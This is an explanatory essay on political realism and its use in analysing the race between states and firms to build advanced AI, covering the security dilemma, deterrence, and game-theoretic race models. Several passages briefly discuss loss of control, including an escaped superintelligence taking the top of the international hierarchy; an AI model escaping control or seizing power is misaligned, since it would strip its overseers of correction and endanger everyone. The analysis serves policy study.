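# Realpolitik and the ethics of power in AI competition between states and firms

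## What do realists say about power and morality?

Political realism is a family of theories that explain international politics by states' concern for power and security. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements or protect them, and most doubt that appeals to justice do much to change how governments act. Realpolitik, the practice that goes with this outlook, is conducting politics by calculation of power and circumstance rather than by principle or ideology. When realists write of states "wanting" or "fearing" things, they mean the people who decide on a country's behalf.

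Power and morality now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because governments and firms are competing to build systems that could bring their owners great power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at almost all cognitive work. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they can no longer correct it. Realists have long written about dangers like a rival's AGI, but loss of control is less familiar to them because the builder may be among the victims.

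### From Melos to Morgenthau

In 416 BCE Athens, at war with Sparta, invaded the island of Melos and offered its people surrender or destruction. The historian Thucydides wrote the negotiation as a dialogue. His Athenian envoys ask the Melians to leave justice out of it, because they say justice matters only between parties equally able to compel each other. Otherwise, they argue, the stronger side takes what it can and the weaker must accept it. The Melians reply that respecting justice is useful to everyone in the long run. They refuse to surrender, trusting in the gods and their Spartan allies, and Athens destroys them.

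*Political Realism in International Relations*, W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that Thucydides distrusted the Athenian envoys' cynicism as much as the Melians' hopes, though many readers have taken the envoys to speak for him. Melos posed no real threat to Athens, and its destruction did not change the course of the war. The Athenians went on to attack Sicily, overestimated their strength and eventually lost to Sparta.

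Niccolò Machiavelli, writing in Florence in the early sixteenth century, separated politics from ethics more sharply than any earlier mainstream Western thinker. He wanted "the effectual truth" about how rulers keep power, and he justified immoral acts where the state needed them. He never denied that those acts were evil, but some of his nineteenth-century followers did. The German historian Heinrich von Treitschke, for example, held that the state's supreme moral duty was to foster its own power, and that treaties bound it only while they were expedient.

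Later theorists of anarchy drew on Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a government live in a condition of war, where each must always be ready to fight. They escape by submitting to a sovereign. Sovereigns have nobody to submit to, so the condition persists among states. Hobbes still thought that reason recommends peace among states and that they can make treaties, though he expected them to interpret the terms to their own advantage.

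Ludwig August von Rochau, a German liberal journalist, coined the word "Realpolitik" in his 1853 book *Grundsätze der Realpolitik* ("Principles of Realpolitik"). The revolutions of 1848 and 1849 had failed to give Germany unity or a constitution, and Rochau blamed fellow liberals who had relied on the justice of their cause to achieve it. He argued that politics has to reckon with the forces that actually hold power in a society, among which he counted public opinion and widely shared ideas. The word later took on a harsher sense, in which any means are acceptable.

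Twentieth-century realism developed in opposition to the idealists who, after the First World War, had hoped to prevent another one through law and international organisation. Their projects included the League of Nations, founded in 1920, and the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which outlawed war. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that groups are much worse than individuals at restraining their own interests for the sake of others, so a nation of decent people may still behave badly.

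In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr claimed that the moral principles a country professes follow from its interests. He argued that powers content with the existing order preach peace because it preserves their position, and that they sincerely mistake their own advantage for the good of the world. Any leader in a contest invites this suspicion when it asks the others to slow down. But Carr conceded that pure realism offers "nothing but a naked struggle for power", and he tried to make room for shared principles again. His political judgement was poor. Korab-Karpowicz faults him for writing about Nazi Germany as though it were a country like any other, one that concessions could satisfy.

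Hans Morgenthau, a German-born American scholar whom Niebuhr influenced, turned these ideas into a general theory in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He traced the struggle for power to a human urge to dominate. The next generation considered this foundation weak because no experiment could confirm it.

### How anarchy sets states against each other

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz developed structural realism, or neorealism, a version of realism that does not rely on human nature. He modelled it on microeconomics. A market pushes firms towards similar conduct whatever their owners are like. Waltz thought the international system does the same to states, because they must first survive, whatever their form of government or ideology.

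The realist argument begins with anarchy. John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, defines anarchy as an ordering principle rather than chaos: the system consists of independent states with no central authority above them. A state under attack has no police to call, and nobody can compel any allies it finds to help, so each state has to provide for its own protection, which realists call self-help.

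Every state also has some capacity to hurt others, and none can be sure how the others will use theirs. Mearsheimer grants that a neighbour may be reliably benign, but argues that nobody can know this with complete certainty and that intentions can change quickly. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, adds that leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors to it. A cautious government will therefore plan for what its neighbours could do as well as for what it thinks they intend.

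Planning of this sort has a side effect, which the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. As Jervis defines it, much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but the navy Britain needed before 1914 to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right about the fleet's purpose but overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

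A little arithmetic shows how two purely defensive states can end up in an arms race. Suppose that A and B have 20 divisions each and covet nothing that the other owns. Each government wants enough troops to beat off an attack by the other's whole army, plus a margin *m* of 10 divisions in case its intelligence is wrong. Let *k* be the number of defending divisions that it takes to stop one attacking division. Each side then wants

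own divisions = *m* + *k* × (the other's divisions).

If *k* is 1, A sees B's 20 divisions and decides it needs 30. B sees A's 30 and decides it needs 40. A then goes to 50, and B to 60. The calculation sets no limit, though bankruptcy or war might stop them. Both governments have more than doubled their armies without lying or wanting any of the other's land, and each lost its margin as soon as the other responded.

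If one defending division can hold off two attackers, *k* is one half. With 20 divisions each, both sides have exactly what they want, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If a scare leads A to build up to 30, B needs only 25 in reply, A then needs only 22.5, and both drift back towards 20. In general, the forces settle at *m*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1 and do not settle otherwise. Jervis argues in words that where defence has the advantage, each reaction is likewise smaller than the increase that provoked it. He also remarks that Lewis Fry Richardson's theory of arms races, which uses equations of this kind, fits the decades before 1914 well.

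So anarchy alone does not determine how severe the security dilemma is. Jervis argues that it also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. Both conditions vary with the period and the technology, and their combinations give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
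| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even contented states behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but all may be able to be fairly secure |
| **Offensive and defensive arms differ** | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; a build-up gives warning | Doubly stable |

Vulnerability also matters, because a state can safely wait to see what others do only if it could survive being cheated. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates predicted catastrophe if the Soviets built the bomb first.

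Beliefs can lead states to compete even where the facts would allow restraint. Before 1914 most European decision makers thought that attack had a large advantage, so they armed and mobilised. Trenches and machine guns then proved them wrong. Jervis also describes a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. He recommended building.

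Another mistake is to assume that the other side knows one's intentions are peaceful. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the new North Atlantic Treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty could only be evidence of Soviet guilt.

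Waltz's second reason for expecting little cooperation was that states care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with their rivals. Suppose a trade agreement would bring state A 10 billion dollars a year and state B 5 billion. Both would be richer, but B may still refuse if its government fears that A will spend the difference on arms. Robert Keohane and Martin (1995), who defend the value of international institutions against Mearsheimer, call the question of relative gains "muddled". Waltz's point is strongest where one side can use its larger gain to threaten the other. Jervis recommends offering a rival larger benefits from cooperation, but he notes in a footnote that this assumes the benefits will not leave the rival better able to threaten the giver.

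Critics of structural realism dispute its claim that anarchy leads states to self-help. Alexander Wendt, the best known of the constructivists, who study how states acquire their interests, replied that "anarchy is what states make of it." After Hitler's rise in the 1930s, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, which gives Wendt some support. Waltz's 1979 forecast that the two-superpower system was likely to persist also hurt the structural realists' case, because the system collapsed within about a decade.

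### How much power is enough?

Structural realists also disagree among themselves, and would give states quite different advice as a result. Waltz, a defensive realist, holds that a state's first concern is to maintain its position in the system. In his view, sensible governments seek only an "appropriate" amount of power, enough to be secure, because seeking more frightens other states into combining against them and is usually self-defeating. Jervis is also a defensive realist, but he puts more emphasis on the conditions under which contented states can live side by side.

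Mearsheimer's offensive realism, set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starts from nearly the same premises. He lists five: anarchy, some offensive capability in every state, uncertainty about intentions, survival as the basic motive, and strategic calculation. He concludes that great powers look for every chance to gain power at their rivals' expense, and that the safest position is to be the hegemon, the only great power in the system. He argues that no government can work out how much power it will need in twenty years, so it had better take what it can now. In his theory, states still hold back when expansion would do them too much harm, and wait for a better moment. He thinks that dominating the whole world is virtually impossible unless one state gains such clear nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation.

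In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of the book, Glenn Snyder (2002) argues that Waltz and Mearsheimer reach such different results because they do not quite share the same premises. Most realists would accept all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions, but aggression follows from them only if great powers also value security so highly that they will keep making sacrifices for more of it. Snyder calls Waltz's states satisficers and Mearsheimer's maximisers. He also notes that the security dilemma is a tragedy of misunderstanding between states that want only to keep what they have. If every great power wants more, each is right to fear the others, so there is plenty of competition but hardly any security dilemma.

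Snyder's objection is strong. Governments differ in how much safety they want and what they will sacrifice or risk for it, and the structure of the international system does not settle either question. Anyone who says that anarchy forces a state to seek supremacy is also assuming something about how much security that state wants, and can fairly be asked to defend that assumption.

### Four claims about morality

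Self-described realists, and people who borrow their language, tend not to distinguish four claims. Suppose a government's scientists warn that its superintelligence project may end in loss of control, and the government is deciding whether to stop while a rival continues. One adviser says the rival will never hold back for moral reasons, because states do not act morally. A second says the government will fare badly if it lets moral feeling decide. A third says leaders have special duties to their own people and must not risk their safety to benefit foreigners. A fourth says right and wrong do not apply between states, so the decision raises no moral question.

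The first claim is descriptive, so the historical record can support or undermine it. The second is about prudence and depends on consequences. The third is an ethical claim that assumes leaders have moral duties. The fourth is scepticism about international morality, and it is hard to reconcile with the third. If no moral standard applies to what states do to each other, a leader who sacrifices the nation out of kindness to a neighbour has at most made a mistake, not committed a moral wrong. The fourth also does not follow from the first, because even if every government broke its promises, doing so could still be wrong.

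The Athenian envoys at Melos asserted the fourth claim. Morgenthau did not, though many people assume he did. His six principles of realism, which he added to the second edition of *Politics Among Nations* in 1954, are fairly clear on this point when read to the end. Jonathan Cristol (2009), in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau*, blames a general misunderstanding of classical realism on teachers' habit of excerpting the principles out of context.

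Hans Morgenthau's fourth principle in *Six Principles of Political Realism* (1978) centres on prudence, which he calls the supreme virtue in politics. He writes that "there can be no political morality without prudence", by which he means weighing the consequences of alternative actions. He gives examples of governments that failed to do this. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939, Britain and France asked whether it had broken the League's Covenant, correctly concluded that it had, and prepared to send troops. They avoided war with Germany and the Soviet Union at once only because Sweden refused to let the troops pass. Morgenthau makes a similar complaint about Western policy towards Communist China. He thought disapproval of its government was justified but did not answer the separate question of whether to deal with it.

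Morgenthau also cites Neville Chamberlain, whose policy of appeasing Hitler was well-intentioned but helped bring on the war. Others explain appeasement differently. Korab-Karpowicz, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly blames the realists of the 1930s, who had worked against collective security through the League of Nations. Jervis argues that the British had learned from 1914 to fear needless spirals of hostility, and so treated an aggressor as if he were merely insecure. Since the same policy can be used to warn against moralism, realism or too much sympathy for a rival's fears, single cases cannot establish a strong version of the prudential claim. Morgenthau's modest version, that good intentions are no substitute for thinking about results, still holds.

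The third claim also comes from Morgenthau's fourth principle. An individual may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish" and accept the consequences, but Morgenthau writes that a state may not make that choice for the people in its care. He treats national survival as a moral principle, and the leader as a trustee who may not sacrifice other people's lives to his own scruples. Max Weber's contrast between an ethics of conviction and an ethics of responsibility, and the philosophers' problem of "dirty hands", address similar questions.

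Morgenthau rejects moral scepticism outright. He says that both individuals and states must judge political action by universal moral principles, applied according to the circumstances of time and place. In his fifth principle of political realism, he accepts that "nations are subject to the moral law" but denies that any nation can be certain what that law requires, or may assume that its own ambitions coincide with it. He aims this warning at crusaders, but it applies equally to a government that thinks its own supremacy is good for everyone.

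Morgenthau's position on the first claim is less clear. He assumes that statesmen "think and act in terms of interest defined as power", and says that history supports this assumption. But he also compares his theory to a painted portrait, which shows the essence of a sitter and leaves out much that a photograph would include. He accepts that the moral restraints on states are real and that international politics would be worse without them.

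Morgenthau seems to take the opposite view in his sixth principle, where he says that the political realist must subordinate other standards, including ethics, to those of politics. On its own, this could make him sound like one of the envoys at Melos. But he adds that each way of thinking has its proper sphere, as economics and law do, and that someone who was nothing but "political man" would be "a beast". The subordination looks like a rule for analysing power, though his wording invites the stronger reading, and Korab-Karpowicz thinks that realism in general tends to slide towards its extreme version.

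Morgenthau tells leaders to protect their own people and to respect the interests of other nations, but he gives no rule for cases where they cannot do both. The duty to one's own people also does not always favour the bolder policy. He grounds that duty in survival, so a government that believed its own AI project might end in loss of control would have to weigh that danger against the danger of falling behind, and it could not determine from the principle alone which is greater.

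## Does realism predict a race for advanced AI?

Realists expect great powers to compete over any technology that could change the balance of power between them. A race is a narrower kind of competition, in which each side speeds up and accepts more risk because it expects the other to do the same. Anarchy alone does not guarantee that competition over AI will become a race.

Realism's forecast for AI depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence, how large and lasting a lead can be, how quickly rivals can copy the leader, and whether governments can tell what AI the others have. Realists who agree about anarchy can still make opposite predictions because they disagree about these facts. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, also thinks that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on how the technology develops.

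### The offensive-realist forecast

Offensive realists have the simplest case for expecting a race. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) writes that survival under anarchy requires a state "to be much more powerful than all the other states". In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) calls great-power competition endemic to the modern system of industrialised states. The Indian magazine India's World, in its summary of the article, quotes him as writing that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete". These claims are about great powers in general, but applied to AI, they suggest that a government that sees its rival building what could be a major source of power should try to build it first.

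Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in a 2019 chapter on AI and global hegemony. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list him among the writers who argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first might be able to take over the world. They also cite him for the idea that a state with such an advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, in which one authority stands above the rest. Mearsheimer thought global hegemony would require clear superiority. If superintelligence gave one state that superiority, it could permanently escape the insecurity of anarchy, and every other state would have to live under its power. Governments that believed this would have little reason to slow down.

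But an offensive realist need not think the prize is that large. According to India's World, Mearsheimer expects China, Russia and the United States to remain the three great powers for the next fifty years. He does not expect China to overtake the United States by 2076, partly because China's population is ageing and shrinking while the United States can add people through immigration. A superintelligence controlled by one state would undermine that forecast, because population would matter much less to a country whose machines could do most of its cognitive work.

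Stephen Walt, a defensive realist at Harvard, has argued that offensive realists exaggerate how much states such as China stand to gain from seeking regional hegemony. According to the host of The International Security Podcast, who summarised his article on the subject, Walt argues that the United States and China are not destined for war and can preserve a peaceful balance of power in East Asia. Walt (2026), in *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*, is less confident that a Chinese bid would fail. Both pieces concern East Asia, but the same reasoning applies to AI, where a defensive realist's forecast also depends on how likely a bid for dominance is to succeed.

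The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks two barely controlled AI races are already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He sees only financial and physical constraints on them. An offensive realist would expect roughly this, but we would see much the same light regulation and heavy spending if the companies were simply pursuing profit.

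### Does AI favour attack or defence?

As with earlier weapons, a government can more safely let a rival get ahead if AI favours defenders over attackers. Nuclear deterrence is the most important case, because a state that can retaliate after any attack has much less to fear from a rival's superior technology.

Deterrence could fail if an attacker were able to find and destroy all of the other side's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or to build a missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could make either possible, by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by designing such a defence. Other analysts worry about new biological weapons.

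*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates the worry about submarines with a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The United States would be relying on submarines designed to hide from much less advanced sensors. Pruet and colleagues do not predict when, or whether, AI will have such an effect.

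In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI or superintelligence would undo nuclear deterrence. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

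A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at nearly the same moment. Fearon points out that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and that nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a strike required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. Real plans have some redundancy, so this figure is only an illustration. The attacker would also have to know its odds, and Fearon cannot see how even AGI could estimate them reliably without real-world trials.

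The defender would also adapt. It could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks more rigorously, or choose targets and timing by a physical random process that no computer could predict without the relevant information. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, they could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces. Against a near-perfect missile shield, a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence this way could be costly and dangerous. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he notes that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

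AI's effect on conventional war is less clear. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better surveillance and targeting make more dangerous. He allows that whoever first exploits AI on the battlefield could seize some territory before the other side adapts, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where better targeting might help. If both sides can penetrate each other's computer systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, which may discourage both from starting one. A state that could disable its rival's systems while protecting its own would have more confidence in such an operation and more reason to start one.

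Rendall and colleagues are less willing to assume limits on what superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this kind of objection, arguing that there is no useful way to discuss policy if one may imagine any capability that the laws of physics allow. He adds that racing would make little sense anyway, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a good reply to people who use a godlike AI as a reason to race, but it does not show that such an AI is impossible, and most of his countermeasures assume that the defender has time to adopt them.

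For AI short of that, Fearon's argument seems strong, and it implies that a nuclear power has much less to lose by coming second. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to a United States protected by nuclear deterrence. This is much less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

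Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what decision makers believe about AI than on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right about deterrence, governments that do not believe him could still race, much as European governments armed before 1914 because they overestimated the advantage of attacking.

### How large is the lead, and who can copy it?

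A small, temporary lead gives nobody much reason to take risks. But if the leader's advantage is likely to grow until nobody can catch up, each government has a strong reason to develop advanced AI first, and a lead of a few months might decide the outcome.

People who expect the lead to grow usually rely on an argument that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point be able to do most AI research, and human researchers will no longer limit its pace. The leader's better systems will then improve themselves faster than the follower's, so the gap will widen. The leader will use its systems to develop weapons and defences, and eventually it will be able to neutralise its opponents easily and at little risk. Supporters of what the paper calls the replacement doctrine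 instead expect AI to take over many human tasks without letting one state prevail over all the others.

The speed of progress matters even if the follower improves at the same rate as the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a single number can measure capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. In general, a lead of *t* months gives an advantage of 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the number of months that capability takes to double. A few months' lead could therefore be very valuable during explosive progress.

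In the same formula, copying reduces the leader's advantage. If the follower needs at most three months to reproduce anything the leader does, *t* never exceeds three, and the advantage in the fast case falls from 64 times to 8. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A thief who steals a finished system avoids the research but still needs chips and electricity to run it. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe a disagreement between people who expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and people who think catching up will become slower and more expensive.

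The race could continue even if copying were easy. Easy copying would reduce the reward for being first, and a government that could count on imitating the leader might prefer to let someone else pay for the research. But the leader would also be unsure of its safety, and might turn to secrecy or faster development to stay ahead of imitators. An offensive realist would expect that reaction if the stakes were high, while a defensive realist would give more weight to the leader's poor prospects of keeping its monopoly.

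All this assumes that the best AI system gives its owner power straight away. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that general-purpose technologies work like this. They argue, mainly from the example of electricity, that such technologies shift power slowly, as they are adopted across an economy, and mostly benefit countries that can spread them through their industries. Pruet and colleagues point out that factory owners first used electricity as a direct substitute for centralised mechanical power, and think people may be making a similar mistake with AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation. In his view, an organisation that cannot absorb AI cannot benefit from it, even when it is readily available.

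Slow adoption can even reverse the order of the contest:

head start in use = copying delay + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time.

Suppose the rival takes a year to copy the leader's new system and four more to spread it through its army and industry. If the leader needs six years to spread it through its own, the rival gets the practical benefits a year earlier. On these numbers, a government worried about relative power would do better to train engineers and reorganise its army than to rush out the next model.

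Fearon also expects delays because, even if an AI system had a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build the factories, settle disputes between organisations and train soldiers to use it. Amadori and colleagues report that believers in the dominance doctrine expect AI to automate key industries too, which would shorten some of these delays. It is less clear how much AI could shorten the political delays. The case for slow adoption is weaker for AI systems that could run whole organisations than for those that remain tools in human organisations.

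The value of winning the race also depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues identify confidence in control as the assumption that separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that an escaped superintelligence might itself become the authority at the top of the international hierarchy. A government that took this possibility seriously would consider it a defeat to build superintelligence first and then lose control of it.

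### Can anyone count AI power?

Realists usually measure military power by things other states can count, such as soldiers, ships and missiles. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is much harder to count, and that existing assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could draw different conclusions about the balance of power from the same AI programmes. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. Each could then go to war thinking it had a good chance of winning, and at least one would be wrong.

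The number of chips is easier to estimate. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million processors dedicated to AI. They do not know whether computing capacity will become a decisive source of national power, and computing capacity is an uncertain guide to what a country's systems can do. A model may fail a task when it answers quickly but succeed when given more computing power to reason, so an outsider who tests it with little computing power may underestimate it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

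Civilian and military AI are also hard to tell apart. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the two are deeply integrated and often work identically, which makes an agreement difficult to monitor without exposing military and economic secrets. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive arms look alike. A data centre built to improve a country's hospitals could also help its army, and a cautious rival would have to allow for both uses.

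Governments that cannot see each other's AI capabilities clearly may be tempted to assume the worst, and two that each overestimate the other can race to close a gap that does not exist. Poor visibility can also lead a government to underestimate a rival. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A government may therefore ignore a dangerous rival project for years, then panic when it notices.

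In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, by contrast, sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on transparency, but rivals who think the first to finish will dominate have strong reasons to hide their progress. If they do, a faster race might shorten the period of uncertainty but give governments even less time to correct their mistakes.

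### What would tell the forecasts apart?

Some of these disagreements should become easier to settle as AI develops. Pruet and colleagues list technical questions that AI developers could help answer, including when AI will accelerate militarily important science and how much computing power it takes to reach key levels of capability. The answers would affect the realist forecasts roughly as follows.

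| Observation | Makes a race more likely | Makes a race less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between leader and rivals as AI takes over AI research | The gap widens despite copying and espionage | Rivals keep catching up within months |
| Survival of nuclear forces | Sensors improve faster than states can hide or replace their weapons | Decoys, dispersal and new means of delivery keep pace |
| Source of economic and military gains | Gains go mainly to the state with the best systems | Gains go to whoever adopts good systems most widely |
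| Estimates of rivals' AI | Governments disagree widely and plan for the worst | Independent estimates agree and hold up later |

If one state gained a clear and secure lead in AI, its behaviour would help to test offensive realism against defensive realism. An offensive realist would expect the state to press on towards dominance, while a defensive realist would expect a sensible government to stop short of that. Pressing on would not prove offensive realism right, because the government might simply want the economic benefits.

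Rising budgets are weak evidence of a race, because AI could be profitable enough for governments and firms to invest heavily even if they had no rivals to fear. Better evidence would be a government that shortened its safety tests or brought forward a dangerous project after learning of a rival's progress, particularly if officials cited the rival as the reason in internal records. Similarly, if a government relaxed its schedule after learning that its rival was further behind than it had thought, fear of the rival had probably been driving the pace.

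## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who expect an AI race add that nobody can get out of it, even if everyone involved knows it may end in catastrophe. From one government's point of view, the argument goes like this:

1. If the rival builds advanced AI, we should build it too, or the rival will dominate us.
2. If the rival holds back, we should still build it, because we will then win outright.
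3. So we should build it whatever the rival does.
4. The rival's government can reason the same way, so both of us will build, though both would prefer that neither did.

If the first two premises are true and each government cares only about its own results, restraint is irrational. But the second premise is doubtful, because a government that may lose control of its AI cannot count on winning outright by building it. If the danger is great enough, it would rather hold back, provided its rival does too.

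*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes two versions of the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that arms control for superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because falling a few months behind could be permanent and each side would fear a breakout by the other. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can build them without using them. In the view he is attacking, building AGI is the same act as firing it, and a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

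### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray.

Game theorists label a player's four possible payoffs as follows:

- *T* (temptation): the player defects while the other cooperates.
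- *R* (reward): both cooperate.
- *P* (punishment): both defect.
- *S* (the sucker's payoff): the player cooperates while the other defects.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. A player does better by defecting whether the other player cooperates (*T* > *R*) or defects (*P* > *S*).

In a stag hunt, *P* is still greater than *S*, but *R* is greater than *T*. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner settles for a rabbit. Each prefers to cooperate if the other will. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. Either both hunt the stag, which they prefer, or both hunt rabbits.

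The LessWrong essay illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them costs 1, and that a country with a monopoly can take 2 from its rival. Then *T* is 1, *R* is 0, *P* is −1 and *S* is −2, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to use the weapons has different payoffs. If neither country strikes, both get 0. If only one strikes, it suffers retaliation and gets −2, while the other gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. The decision to strike is therefore a stag hunt, because neither country wants to strike unless it expects the other to.

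Aschenbrenner's fear of a breakout is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two governments that would both rather stop can still race because each expects the other to. They can stop once each is confident that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

### Cutting corners to win

Formal work on the AI race began with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016. They assumed that several teams would all try to build the first powerful AI, and asked how much safety each would give up to win, rather than whether any would stop.

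Each team has some level of capability, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, then with *n* teams each chooses

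*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two teams have maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* is 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the two teams' enmity leads them to take full precautions, which eliminates the risk. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because cutting corners then compensates less for a lack of skill.

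Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can increase the risk of disaster. If the two hostile teams learn exactly how capable both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who knows that the other team is close behind will take fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. This counts against Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a more transparent race might be more stable, at least for transparency about who is ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement needs.

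In this model, a team with maximum enmity considers a rival's success just as bad as a disaster, so it has no reason to let the rival win safely rather than risk a disaster itself. Later models allow a disaster to be much worse than losing, which makes restraint possible.

### How much danger changes the game?

The LessWrong essay gives the simplest version. Let *W* be the gain from winning, and suppose the loser loses the same amount. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and *D* the size of the loss that everyone then suffers. If nobody builds, nothing changes, so *R* is 0. The other payoffs are:

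- *T* = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*
- *P* = −*qD*, because each side is equally likely to win if both build
- *S* = −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

*P* is greater than *S* whatever the numbers, as long as catastrophe is not certain. So if the rival is going to build, it is better to build too, and the first premise of the common argument holds. The second premise requires *T* to be greater than 0. It fails, and the game becomes a stag hunt, once

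*q* > 1/(1 + *D*/*W*).

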